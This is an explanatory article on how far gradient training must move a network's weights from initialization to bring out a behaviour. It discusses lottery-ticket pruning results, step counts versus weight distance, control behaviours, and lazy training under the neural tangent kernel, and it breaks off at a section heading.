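# Gradient Steps and Distance from Initialization as Measures of How Latent a Behaviour Is

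## Why "already present in the network" needs a measure of cost

People who study neural networks sometimes claim that a behaviour was "already present" in a network before training, and that training only brought it out. They say this about networks with random weights and about large pretrained models that show a new behaviour after a little extra training. One way to make the claim precise is to measure how many training steps it takes to get from the starting weights to weights that show the behaviour, or how far apart the two sets of weights are. The parts of this measure come from learning theory, experiments on fine-tuning (further training of an already trained network) and arguments on internet forums, but no single paper proposes it.

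### Weights, loss and gradient steps

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog". It consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes the outputs of the layer before it, multiplies each one by a number, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The multipliers are the network's weights, one for each connection between two neurons. A layer's width is its number of neurons, and a network's depth is its number of layers.

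A network's weights need starting values before training, called the initialization, and these are usually drawn at random. The randomness matters because neurons in a layer whose weights all started at the same value would compute the same thing and receive the same corrections. A freshly initialized network already computes something, but its outputs have nothing to do with dogs.

Training changes the weights so as to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A gradient step moves all the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

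new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The experimenter chooses the learning rate. Most people use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step.

A network with a single weight w and a loss of (w − 3)² starts at w = 0 and trains with a learning rate of 0.1. The first gradient is −6, so the first step moves w to 0.6. The next gradient is −4.8, which moves w to 1.08. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap to the best value, w = 3. After 11 steps, w is within 0.3 of that value and about 2.7 from where it started.

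### The trivialisation problem

Pruning a network means deleting some of its connections by setting their weights to zero and leaving the other weights unchanged. A mask is the list of ones and zeros that records which connections stay, and a subnetwork is what remains after pruning. A five-step argument using these terms leads from uncontroversial premises to an awkward conclusion.

1. A network with N connections has 2^N possible masks, and so 2^N subnetworks.
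2. Take any behaviour that some smaller, trained network shows. For a given subnetwork of the right shape inside a random network, there is a tiny but non-zero probability q that its weights happen to lie close enough to the trained weights to produce the same behaviour.
3. As the random network gets wider, the number S of candidate subnetworks grows so fast that the probability that none of them works, roughly (1 − q)^S, falls towards zero.
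4. A network contains a behaviour if one of its subnetworks shows it.
5. So a sufficiently wide random network contains the behaviour. Nothing in the argument depended on which behaviour it was, so the network contains all the others too.

The trivialisation problem is that "already present in the network" can be true of every behaviour, in which case it gives no information about any one of them. For example, the same random network "contains" a classifier that labels dogs correctly and another that labels every dog a teapot.

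Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues offered the counting in the first three steps as intuition for networks of unlimited width, in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*. It is not a proof, because the expression (1 − q)^S treats the subnetworks as independent draws, although they share weights. But the group also searched for such subnetworks and found them.

Their method, edge-popup, gives every weight a score. On each pass the network uses only the weights with the top k% of scores in each layer, and SGD then adjusts the scores, raising them for connections that would push the next neuron in a direction that reduces the loss. The weights never change. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the subnetworks matched fully trained networks once the random network was deep or wide enough. On ImageNet, a much larger and harder set of photographs, a random Wide ResNet-50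 (a standard image network with extra width) contained a subnetwork that matched a trained ResNet-34 while using fewer weights. However, no subnetwork on ImageNet did as well as the trained version of the full network it came from.

The effect of varying k, the percentage of weights the mask keeps, matters most for whether the ability was already present in the network. Accuracy was best when k was between 30% and 70%, which Ramanujan and colleagues attribute to the number of possible masks being largest at 50%. As k approached 100%, the outputs became random, so the intact network could not classify images.

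### How wide the random network has to be

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, replaced the intuition with a theorem. Fix a target ReLU network of depth l and width n that takes d input numbers, with bounds on the size of its weights. Draw a second network of depth 2l with weights spread uniformly between −1 and 1. If the second network is wide enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ it has a subnetwork whose output differs from the target's by at most ε, on every input of length up to 1. "Wide enough" means polynomial in d, n, l and 1/ε, and when n and d are equal the explicit width is about

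64 · n⁵ · l² / ε² · log(2n²l/δ).

For a target with three layers, 100 inputs and 100 neurons per layer, with ε and δ both at 0.01, that comes to roughly 9 × 10¹⁷ neurons per layer. Nobody will build a network that large, so one could fairly object that real networks are far too small for the trivialisation problem to arise.

That answer did not last long. In the proof by Malach and colleagues, each target weight has to find one random weight that lies close to it, which takes on the order of 1/ε tries. Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, noticed that several random weights can add up to the target. Twenty random numbers have about a million different subsets, and the sums of those subsets crowd the interval so densely that one of them almost certainly lands near any value one names. The number of random weights needed per target weight then grows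 only with log(1/ε). For a target of width d and depth l, they proved that a random network of depth 2l and width

O(d · log(dl / min{ε, δ}))

is enough. The O hides a constant, but for the example above the rest of the expression gives about 1,000 neurons per layer.

Malach and colleagues fix a target and then show that a random network probably contains it. Pensia and colleagues also prove the stronger result that a single random network probably contains every target of the given size at once (again with bounded weights). Their theorem shows that the trivialisation problem arises at widths people actually use.

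Both groups prove that a good mask exists, but finding it can be hard. Malach and colleagues point out that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find the best mask in every case, because it would also solve learning problems that computer scientists believe to be hard. Pensia and colleagues tried their construction on a small digit classifier with 397,000 weights and kept its 97.19% accuracy, but solving for the subsets took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores and required the trained classifier as a target.

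### What "contains a dog detector" could mean

The idea behind these results goes back to a more modest claim by Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) proposed that a random network contains a small subnetwork that can be trained alone, from its original starting weights, to match the full network's accuracy with at most as much training as the full network. The subnetwork still needs training. Frankle and Carbin find it by training the full network, deleting the smallest weights, resetting the remaining weights to their initial values and repeating the process. Readers soon turned this into a looser picture, in which useful circuits are present in the random network from the start and training just selects them.

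Forum discussion of that picture has focused on what it would mean for a random network to contain a dog detector. On the strictest reading, some neuron in the intact network already responds to dogs and to little else. A sceptic can rule this out by counting. The number of possible circuits grows faster than exponentially with their size, so no network will ever have enough neurons to cover most of them. Very small circuits, such as edge detectors, may well turn up by chance. Dog detectors are presumably more special than an average circuit, but the sceptic doubts that they are special enough to be among the small fraction of possible circuits that the network contains.

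On a weaker reading, a dog detector is already present if some weighted sum of neurons in a layer responds to dogs. This is still a demanding test, and gradient descent could easily use such a sum because it would only have to learn the sum's weights. A related proposal counts whatever a linear approximation of the network around its starting weights can express. On the weakest reading, a dog detector is present if pruning everything else would leave one.

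The defender of the looser picture has a good reply to the counting argument. There are many possible circuits, but there are also many subgraphs, and the logarithmic bound of Pensia and colleagues shows that the number of subgraphs keeps up with the number of circuits at modest widths. The sceptic can grant this and still object that SGD adjusts the intact network. There, the neurons of the would-be detector also receive signals from thousands of connections outside it, and those signals drown out any response to dogs. If none of those neurons correlates with dogs, nothing in particular leads SGD to strengthen them, so the fact that pruning can reveal a circuit does not imply that gradient descent will find it. The defender can answer that every connection belongs to many circuits, good and bad, and that the gradient sums the connection's contributions to all of them. That may be right,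 but it is a claim about how training proceeds, and the existence of a mask does not establish it.

One example from this debate shows how little it takes for a circuit to count as present under pruning. In this hypothetical network, every pair of neurons has many parallel connections, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, plus a matching set of negative ones. Keeping some connections and deleting the rest can give the pair any total weight between −1 and 1. For instance, keeping only 1/2 and 1/8 gives 0.625. Ten positive connections are enough to reach every multiple of 1/1024 up to 1023/1024. Pruning can therefore turn this network into any circuit with the same neurons and weights in that range. Yet before pruning, the positive and negative connections cancel and all the pairs are identical. It would be strange to say that this network contains a dog detector, or anything else. The construction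 of Pensia and colleagues works in much the same way, with random numbers in place of the powers of two.

The other comparison is with a sculptor who says that the statue was always inside the stone and that he only removed the excess. He is technically right, but his carving determined how this statue differs from the others he could have made from the same block. The block contributed little more than an upper limit on size.

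The comparison with a block of stone has limits. Most functions that fit a set of training examples would do badly on new ones, yet trained networks often do well on them, so the starting network and the training procedure together must favour some functions over others. Frankle and Carbin also found direct evidence that the initial weights matter. In their experiments on handwritten digits, a winning subnetwork kept the original accuracy until only about 3% of the weights remained. When they kept the same mask but drew new random weights, accuracy began to fall at 21%. The mask was useful only with the weights for which they had found it. A random network is therefore not quite uniform, and a good account of latent behaviour should reflect which functions it favours.

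### The information in the mask

Alongside their main theorem, Pensia and colleagues proved a lower bound on how many connections a random network needs if its masks are to cover every target layer. A target layer with d inputs and d outputs has d² weights, so at precision ε there are roughly (1/ε)^(d²) noticeably different targets. A random network with N connections has 2^N masks, and each mask yields one function. To cover all the targets, N must therefore be at least of the order of d² · log(1/ε). For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is about 66,000 yes-or-no choices, so picking the mask takes about as much information as writing down the target's weights directly.

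*Supermasks in Superposition* (2020) shows the same thing with many tasks. A single network with fixed random weights learns thousands of tasks in sequence, each through its own mask. Because the weights are the same for every task, whatever is specific to a task has to come from its mask. According to the paper, training a mask takes about as much compute as training the weights.

Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024) formalize this trade in *No Free Prune*. They define a pruned network's effective number of parameters as, up to logarithmic factors, the number of surviving weights plus the mutual information between the mask and the training data, which is how many bits the mask reveals about the data. A mask that keeps 5% of the weights can hold up to 0.29 bits per original weight, or almost six bits per surviving weight. A heavily pruned network may therefore hold a lot of learned information in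 the choice of which weights were removed. Kumar and colleagues use this to explain why methods that try to pick the mask at initialization, without training the full network, had barely beaten random pruning in earlier tests. They argue that the good subnetworks exist, but that finding them takes information that only training extracts from the data. Their theorem covers networks that fit noisy data more closely than the noise level, and applying it in practice requires assuming that masks found through training carry far more information than masks chosen at the start. Their experiments support this assumption but don't settle whether it holds.

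Premise 4 of the trivialisation argument is therefore the one to reject. "Some subnetwork shows the behaviour" ignores the work of choosing that subnetwork, which can be as much as training from scratch. Anyone who claims that a behaviour is present has to state how much work it takes to bring it out.

### Steps and distance as candidate costs

Whether a behaviour counts as already present in a network depends heavily on how much of the network one allows oneself to change. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) took small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with random weights. They trained only the layers that encode the input and decode the output, and left the rest random. At a width of 1024, these networks reached 100% accuracy on four tasks: addition modulo 199, ten-digit addition, looking up an earlier item in a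 sequence, and checking whether parentheses balance. When the researchers trained only the decoding layer, accuracy on new modular sums was 0.4%.

Their test can also come out negative, whereas a test of presence under pruning would find every behaviour in a wide enough network. When trained to memorise arbitrary pairings of numbers, a random transformer with trained encodings got 4.5% of them right, against 80.5% for a fully trained one. Those networks had a width of only 128, and at a width of 16 the random transformers did poorly on most of the algorithmic tasks too, so the contrast between memorising and calculating is less clear than it looks. Even per trainable weight, though, the random transformer stored only a seventh as much as the fully trained one.

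A measure must first, then, separate behaviours from one another. A test can fail to do this without anyone noticing until they run it on a random network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports such a failure for automatic scores of how interpretable a model's features are. Earlier work on one-layer transformers had found that such scores did distinguish trained networks from random ones, so a test that works at one scale may stop working at another.

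There are two candidate measures of cost in training. One is the step count, the number of updates a given optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) needs before the network first passes a stated test for the behaviour. The other is the distance the network has to move from its starting weights, where the list of all weights is treated as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. On either measure, a latent behaviour is one that the network does not show at its starting weights but can reach at a stated cost, and a more latent behaviour has a higher cost.

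For pruning, distance is already a more sensible measure than bare existence. In one of the two weight initializations that Ramanujan and colleagues used, all the weights in a layer have the same size and only their signs are random. Deleting 70% of the weights in each layer then moves the network 84% (the square root of 0.7) as far as setting every weight to zero would. This very large distance is consistent with the finding that the intact network classified at random. But every mask that keeps 30% of the weights in each layer produces a network at exactly this distance, whether or not that network classifies images correctly. Distance can rank behaviours only if the weights are free to change in any direction, so that an easy behaviour can lie closer to the initialization.

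The second requirement is that the measure should not depend on arbitrary choices, but both candidates do. In the example with one weight, a learning rate of 0.1 took 11 steps to come within 0.3 of the best value. A learning rate of 0.05 takes 22, although the problem is the same and the weight still moves 2.7. The learning rate doesn't affect distance in this example, but distance depends on how we write the network down, since two quite different lists of weights can compute exactly the same function.

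## How steps and distance are defined and counted

To measure how far a network is from a behaviour, we need a test that every point in weight space (every possible list of weights) either passes or fails. For example, a dog classifier might pass if it labels at least 90% of 1,000 new photographs correctly. Let B be the set of points that pass. B is usually enormous. *Stochastic Mirror Descent on Overparameterized Nonlinear Models* (Azizan, Lale and Hassibi, 2019) considers networks with more weights, p, than training examples, n. The points that fit every example exactly then typically form a surface with p − n dimensions. With a million weights and 50,000 examples, that surface has 950,000 dimensions.

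### Three distances and a step count

Let w₀ be the starting weights and w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on the weights after each update. The symbol ‖a − b‖ stands for the straight-line distance between two points, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between their weights. Four quantities then describe the cost of reaching B:

- Step count: T, the first update after which the weights lie in B.
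- Displacement: ‖w_T − w₀‖.
- Path length: ‖w₁ − w₀‖ + ‖w₂ − w₁‖ + … + ‖w_T − w_(T−1)‖.
- Minimal distance: the smallest value of ‖w − w₀‖ for any w in B.

For any run that reaches B, they obey

minimal distance ≤ displacement ≤ path length.

The first inequality holds because w_T is in B, so it can't be closer to the start than the closest point in B. The second holds because no route between two points is shorter than a straight line. For example, suppose a network has two weights, starts at (0, 0) and passes the test whenever its first weight is at least 3. If one update takes it to (0, 4) and the next to (3, 4), the step count is 2, the minimal distance is 3, the displacement is 5 and the path length is 7.

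The path length is at most the number of steps, T, times the length of the longest step. If no step is longer than s, a run therefore needs at least (minimal distance)/s steps, but it may need far more.

As Azizan and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can compute the minimal distance of a large network by searching B. A successful run gives an upper bound on the minimal distance, because the run's displacement is at least that large, but a failed run gives no bound, since B may lie close by in a direction that training did not take. It is therefore easier to show that a behaviour is near the start than that it is far away.

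A lower bound on the minimal distance has to come from theory. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, prove one for networks that must fit their training examples exactly. If moving the weights by one unit never changes the list of outputs by more than β, the minimal distance is at least the initial error divided by β. They also give conditions under which the three distances nearly agree. If every direction of change in the outputs responds to the weights at a rate between α and β, these rates stay fairly stable near the initial weights, and the learning rate is small enough, then gradient descent reaches an exact fit and its path length is at most 4β/α times the minimal distance.

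Without such conditions, the gap can be much wider. *Path Length Bounds for Gradient Descent and Flow* (Gupta, Balakrishnan and Ramdas, 2019) compares the path length with the distance to the nearest point of lowest loss. For a quadratic loss, its bound on the ratio of path length to distance grows only with the square root of log κ, where κ is the ratio of the steepest to the shallowest curvature. For general convex losses (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), its best upper bound grows exponentially with the number of weights. The loss of a deep network is usually not convex.

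### What each quantity depends on

For a given test and starting weights, the minimal distance depends only on the network and the metric (the rule for measuring distance). Displacement and path length also depend on the route training takes. Azizan and colleagues trained an image classifier from the same starting weights with each of four algorithms until it labelled every training image correctly. The largest displacement was about 3.5 times that of SGD, although the minimal distance was the same for all four.

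The step count depends on the loss, the training data, the batch size and the optimiser. In *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) counted the steps that networks needed to reach a set error on new examples, in 35 combinations of model, dataset and training algorithm. They tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size. Doubling the batch size at first halved the number of steps, but the gains then shrank, and eventually larger batches stopped reducing the count. The batch size at which this happened varied widely between combinations.

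Shallue and colleagues also discuss counting the training examples processed instead of the steps. A run that takes less training by one count may not by the other. When doubling the batch size halves the steps, the number of examples stays the same. Once the step count has stopped falling, doubling the batch size doubles the number of examples. A report that a behaviour appeared "after only 50 steps" is therefore hard to interpret without the batch size.

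### Reaching 0.5 and reaching 0.99

A variant of the earlier one-weight example shows how much the threshold matters. The weight again starts at 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, but the loss is now (w − 1)²/2, so each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1. After t steps,

w = 1 − 0.9^t.

The run passes a test of w ≥ 0.5 at step 7, where w is about 0.52, and a test of w ≥ 0.99 at step 44. The stricter test roughly doubles the minimal distance, from 0.5 to 0.99, but increases the step count about sixfold.

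The difference widens as the test gets stricter. Reaching w = 0.999 takes 66 steps, and each further tenfold reduction in the gap between w and 1 takes about 22 more steps, although the distance never exceeds 1. If the test required exactly w = 1, the minimal distance would be 1, but no finite number of steps would be enough, because the run approaches 1 without reaching it.

Changing the loss changes these counts even if the set B stays the same. With a loss of |w − 1|/5 and the same learning rate, every step has length 0.02 until w reaches 1, so the run takes 25 steps to reach 0.5 and 50 to reach 0.999. With the original loss, the run needed fewer steps to pass the loose test (7) but more to pass the strict one (66). The order of two behaviours can likewise reverse between a loose and a strict test if one of them appears in rough form early but takes many more steps to become reliable.

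Large experiments also show that early and late steps measure different things. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained 2,187 image classifiers with varied settings and counted the steps each took to reduce its training loss to 0.1, then the steps from 0.1 to 0.01. They compared both counts with the generalization gap, which is how much worse a network does on new images than on its training images. Networks that took more steps to reach 0.1 tended to have a smaller gap (rank correlation −0.26). The correlation for the later steps was only −0.09.

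A behaviour twice as far from initialization as another doesn't necessarily involve twice as large a change in what the network does. *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space* (Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording, 2018) tracked how much an image classifier's outputs changed as its weights moved. A given movement of the weights generally changed the outputs more early in training than later. The ratio of output change to weight movement levelled off around when the error on new images stopped improving.

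### Steady motion and random walks

The one-weight run always moves in the same direction, but SGD on a large network does not. Each batch gives a slightly different gradient, so part of every step is noise. Suppose every step has length s. If all the steps point the same way, the displacement after T steps is sT. If each step points in an independent random direction, the run is a random walk and the displacement is typically s√T. This is because the squared displacement equals the sum of the squared step lengths plus terms that compare the directions of different steps, and in a random walk those terms average to zero.

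After T = 10,000 steps of length s = 0.01, steady motion ends 100 from initialization and a random walk typically ends 1 away. The path length is 100 in both cases. Doubling this distance from initialization takes twice as many steps in steady motion and about four times as many in a random walk.

Real training follows neither rule throughout. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) distinguishes a drift phase, in which the gradient is large compared with the noise, from a diffusion phase after the training error has levelled off. *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks* (2020) found that displacement, measured over windows of 1,000 steps, grew faster than in a random walk early in training and more slowly later.

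In *Train longer, generalize better*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) measured displacement from the initial weights and found that it grew still more slowly, with the logarithm of the number of steps, during the first phase of training, when the learning rate was high. They suggest that the network has to cross or go around barriers in the loss, which get higher the farther it travels. Under this rule, doubling the displacement squares the step count, so a behaviour twice as far away as one that appears at step 100 would appear at step 10,000. Converting steps into distance therefore requires measuring the particular run.

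The network's parameters also keep moving after its performance has stopped improving. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) took five trained image classifiers and trained them for another ten passes through the data. Step length stayed nearly constant, and the networks moved steadily farther from where the extra training began. Displacement measured at the end of a run can therefore include a lot of movement the behaviour did not require. The definition above avoids this by stopping at the first update that enters B.

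### Fixing the test, the data and the seeds

A step count or distance is meaningful only when reported with the test and its threshold, the training data used to reach the behaviour, the number of random seeds, and the same measurement for a control behaviour.

The definition of the test includes how often the experimenter runs it. Jiang and colleagues estimated the training loss from 100 random batches because repeatedly computing it on the whole training set took too much compute. Infrequent or approximate checks make the first passing step less exact, and a noisy run may pass once by luck and then fail again. Jiang and colleagues discarded the runs that never passed, which were fewer than 5% of their networks. In a study of latent behaviour, discarding failed runs would make the behaviour look easier to reach than it is, so the study should report the failure rate with its results.

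Reports of distance also need to state the units and whether the figure covers all the weights. *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?* (2024) sums the squared differences between the weights without taking the square root, so doubling the distance quadruples the reported value. Cockpit, a tool for monitoring training, records a separate distance for each group of weights. The total distance is the square root of the sum of their squares, so two groups that move 3 and 4 units give a total of 5.

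Training data can affect both the path training takes and the set B of parameters that pass the test for the behaviour. If passing means fitting every training example, adding examples can only shrink B, so the minimal distance stays the same or rises. The data also determine how much training teaches the network about the behaviour. Even a few steps on large batches of worked examples may supply most of what it needs to know. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) addresses this problem with an information-based measure intended to distinguish bringing out a latent capability from teaching a new one.

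A random seed sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Azizan and colleagues trained a standard image network from eight random starts and got displacements within about 5% of one another, although the networks ended up in very different places. Each endpoint was less than half as far from its own start as from any other start. Results for other behaviours may vary more between seeds, and measuring that variation requires more than one run.

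### Why a cost needs a control

Whether 500 steps is many or few depends on how many steps other behaviours take. A control behaviour, used for comparison, is one that the starting network gives no particular advantage in learning, such as giving each image a randomly chosen label. The control should use the same network, the same number of examples and an equally strict test. Zhong and Andreas's task of memorising arbitrary pairs of numbers can serve as a control for their arithmetic tasks.

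*Generalization in Deep Networks* (2019) argued that the distance a network moves from its random initialization helps explain why it does well on new data. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) reported that networks trained until their loss fell to 0.1 moved farther when more of their labels were wrong. Distance can therefore distinguish memorising noise from learning a regular pattern.

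Comparing against a control also makes the measure less dependent on arbitrary choices such as the learning rate. In the one-weight example, halving the learning rate raises the two step counts from 7 and 44 to 14 and 90, but their ratio only changes from 6.3 to 6.4. More complicated optimisers may not preserve the ratio as well.

For pretrained networks, a control network is often more useful than a control behaviour. Class unlearning tries to make a trained classifier lose its ability to recognise one class. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tested whether further training could restore ten such classes, each removed from a separate copy of the network. An unlearning method called Negative Gradient+ reduced accuracy on the removed class to 0%, and one relearning method raised it to 73% on average. The same relearning method raised accuracy from 0% to 85% in control networks that had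 been retrained without the class. These networks had presumably learned features from the other classes that made the missing one easy to learn, so recovery after unlearning is weak evidence that knowledge of the class itself survived.

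## Lazy training: why wide networks fit almost anything near their starting weights

A network can fit its training data while its weights hardly move. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call this lazy training, and several groups have proved that very wide networks train this way under common choices of initial weights. Any measure of latency based on distance must account for this, because almost every behaviour in such a network is close to the starting weights.

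### The linearisation

Write f(x; w) for the output of a network with weights w on an input x, and suppose the output is a single number. Let g(x) be the gradient of that output, rather than of the loss, taken at the starting weights w₀. For small changes in the weights,

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + g(x) · (w − w₀),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The right-hand side is the linearisation of the network. It is linear in the weights but not in the input. g(x) can depend on a photograph in a complicated way, so a linearised network may still be able to recognise dogs.

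For example, a network with two weights, a and b, might have the output a·b·x. At a = b = 1 and x = 1, both entries of the gradient are 1, so the linearisation is 1 + (a − 1) + (b − 1). If both weights rise to 1.1, the true output is 1.21 and the linearisation gives 1.2. If both rise to 2, the true output is 4 and the linearisation gives 3.

### The tangent kernel

Suppose the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, where the error eᵢ is the output on training example xᵢ minus its target. A gradient step with learning rate η then changes the weights by −η times the sum of all the eᵢ·g(xᵢ). To first order, the output on any input x changes by

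−η · [K(x, x₁)·e₁ + K(x, x₂)·e₂ + …], where K(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′).

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. For N training examples, it is an N × N table with an entry for each pair of examples. A large entry means that correcting the output on one example also changes the output on the other.

In the two-weight network, K(x, x′) = 2xx′, so a step that raises the output on x = 1 raises the output on x = 2 twice as much. If the error is 2 on x = 1 and −1 on x = 2, the two corrections cancel and the step does nothing. This happens because the network can only multiply its input by a constant, so no choice of weights would fit both targets. With a well-conditioned kernel, training shrinks every combination of errors at a rate of at least λ, the kernel's smallest eigenvalue.

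### Why the weights stay close

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the standard proof for gradient flow, an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Training time t corresponds to the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Let E(t) be the overall error, the square root of the summed squared errors, and let Λ be the largest eigenvalue of K, which is the fastest rate at which any combination of errors shrinks.

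1. As long as the kernel shrinks every combination of errors at a rate of at least λ, the error decays exponentially: E(t) ≤ E(0)·e^(−λt).
2. The weights move at a speed of at most √Λ · E(t). Adding up this speed over all of training gives a path length of at most √Λ · E(0)/λ. With λ = 1, Λ = 4 and an initial error of 5, the path is never longer than 10, however long training goes on.
3. If the gradients g(x) hardly change within that distance of w₀, neither does the kernel, so it remains well-conditioned.

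This reasoning seems circular, because exponential decay requires a well-conditioned kernel, which requires small movement, which requires exponential decay. A proof by contradiction avoids the problem. Let the kernel's minimum rate start at 2λ, and suppose it first falls to λ at some time τ. Until τ the error decays exponentially, so the weights are still within the distance in step 2. But if the gradients are stable enough within that distance, the minimum rate cannot have fallen as far as λ. So there is no such τ, and the argument holds throughout training.

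Step 3 uses the network's width. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, restate an earlier result for a ball of any fixed radius around w₀. If the number of neurons per layer, n, is large enough, then with high probability the length of g(x) stays below a constant throughout the ball, and the rate at which g(x) changes is at most of order 1/√n, up to a power of log n.

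A network with one hidden layer is enough to show why. It adds up the outputs of n neurons and divides by √n. The gradient has n entries of order 1/√n, one for each hidden weight, so its length is of order 1. Changing one hidden weight changes only its own neuron's entry, also at a rate of order 1/√n. The gradient's length therefore depends on all the neurons, while how fast the gradient can change depends only on the most sensitive one.

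As the network gets wider, the kernel at initialization also approaches a fixed table that doesn't depend on the random draw. For the usual nonlinear functions and distinct training inputs, this limiting table has a positive λ, so the radius in step 2 stays about the same while the gradients inside it become more stable. Wide networks therefore satisfy the condition that Oymak and Soltanolkotabi needed for their bound on path length, which is that the outputs respond to the weights at fairly stable rates near the start.

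### How far each weight moves

How far a wide network's weights move during training depends on how the network is parametrised. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) uses the NTK parametrisation, in which every weight starts as a random number of size about 1 and each layer divides its sums by the square root of its number of inputs. The total distance the weights move then stays roughly constant as the width n grows, while the norm of the starting weights increases. A layer that connects n neurons to n others has n² weights, so its weight vector starts with a norm of about n.

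At n = 1,000, such a layer has a million weights, and a total movement of 1, spread evenly, changes each of them by 0.001. The output responds to each weight at a rate of about 0.001, so each change shifts the output by about 0.000001. If these shifts all have the same sign, they add up to about 1. Lee and colleagues point out that each weight's movement vanishes in the limit, but the joint effect on the output doesn't.

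They checked the scaling by training networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits for 131,072 steps, at a range of widths n. The distance the weights between hidden layers moved, divided by their initial norm, fell like 1/n. For the input and output layers, which have far fewer weights, it fell like 1/√n. The relative change in the kernel fell at a rate close to 1/n.

The more common standard parametrisation leaves out the division and instead starts the weights at a size of about 1/√n. With suitable learning rates for each layer, the two versions of a network train identically. But in the standard version, the weights between hidden layers and their movement are both √n times smaller. As width grows, the distance these weights move in the same run therefore shrinks in the standard version, while it stays constant in the version with the division. The relative movement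 of these layers is 1/n in both.

### Lazy training without width

Even a model with a single weight can be lazy. For example, consider a model with output w + w²/2, a starting weight of w = 0 and a target output of 1. Its linearisation at the start is w, which gives a solution of w = 1, while the true solution is about 0.73. If we multiply the output by a factor α = 100 and keep the target at 1, the linearisation gives 0.01, almost exactly the true solution of about 0.00995. The true solution is also about 74 times closer to the start than before.

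Chizat and colleagues give a criterion that predicts this. To remove an error, the weights have to move by about the error divided by the gradient. Along the way the gradient changes by about the curvature times that movement. Training is lazy when this change is small compared with the gradient itself, which means

error × curvature / gradient² ≪ 1.

Here the error is the distance from the initial outputs to their targets, and the other two quantities are the sizes of the first and second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. In the one-weight model, the ratio is 1 without the factor and 0.01 with it. In general, α multiplies both the gradient and the curvature, so the ratio falls in proportion to 1/α as long as the initial error doesn't grow. The initial output has to be close to zero for this to hold, because α would otherwise magnify it too. An experimenter can ensure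 this by subtracting the starting network's output, or by pairing every neuron with a copy that contributes with the opposite sign.

Chizat and colleagues prove that, for an initial output of zero and a fixed training time, the weights move a distance of at most order 1/α from their starting values and differ from those of the linearised model by at most order 1/α². They also divide the loss by α² so that the outputs still improve at a normal speed. With that adjustment, raising α from 1,000 to 10,000 cuts the distance moved about tenfold and leaves the number of steps nearly unchanged.

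Width works through the same kind of scale. If a network with one hidden layer of m neurons adds up their outputs and divides by √m, the ratio in the criterion shrinks like 1/√m. If it divides by m instead, the bound on the ratio no longer shrinks, and the network need not become lazy at any width. (The section on feature learning takes up such networks.)

### Lazy networks compared with ordinary ones

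Chizat and colleagues tested whether laziness explains the success of real image classifiers. They trained VGG-11, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with values of α from 1 to 10 million. Accuracy fell substantially as α grew and then levelled off. They then widened VGG-11 eightfold and a ResNet, another standard network, sevenfold, and trained each both lazily and normally.

| Network | Lazy, training images | Lazy, new images | Ordinary, training images | Ordinary, new images |
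|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, widened | 61.0% | 61.7% | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| ResNet, widened | 55.0% | 56.7% | 99.4% | 91.0% |

The lazy networks also did worse than earlier linear methods, which classify images from untrained features and had reached 82.3% and 84.2% accuracy on new images. Chizat and colleagues mention a specially designed linearised network that had reached 77.4%, so some of the gap comes from the choice of network.

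The low accuracy on the training images is surprising, because these networks had far more weights than they needed to fit every label. Chizat and colleagues attribute it to a badly conditioned kernel, which makes some combinations of errors shrink so slowly that training ends long before correcting them. Training may therefore fail to reach weights that fit the labels in any realistic number of steps, even if those weights are very close to the starting ones.

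Lazy training can also hurt performance on new inputs even when the network fits its training data. In a smaller experiment, a network with 50 hidden neurons was trained on 1,000 examples to imitate a network with three. The larger the random starting weights, the lazier the training was and the worse the network did on new inputs. In a two-dimensional version, ordinary training moved the neurons into line with the three in the target network, whereas lazy training fitted the examples almost perfectly with the neurons still close to where they had started.

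Lee and colleagues trained a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer on all of CIFAR-10 and found that its linearisation predicted the course of training well. They think a surprising number of realistic networks may be in this nearly linear regime. Chizat and colleagues accept that wide networks can be lazy, but argue that the ones that perform well are far from that limit. The two sets of results are compatible, since Lee and colleagues used learning rates small enough to approximate gradient flow. They also found that the mismatch between a network and its linearisation grew with the size of the dataset.

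### How long the approximation lasts

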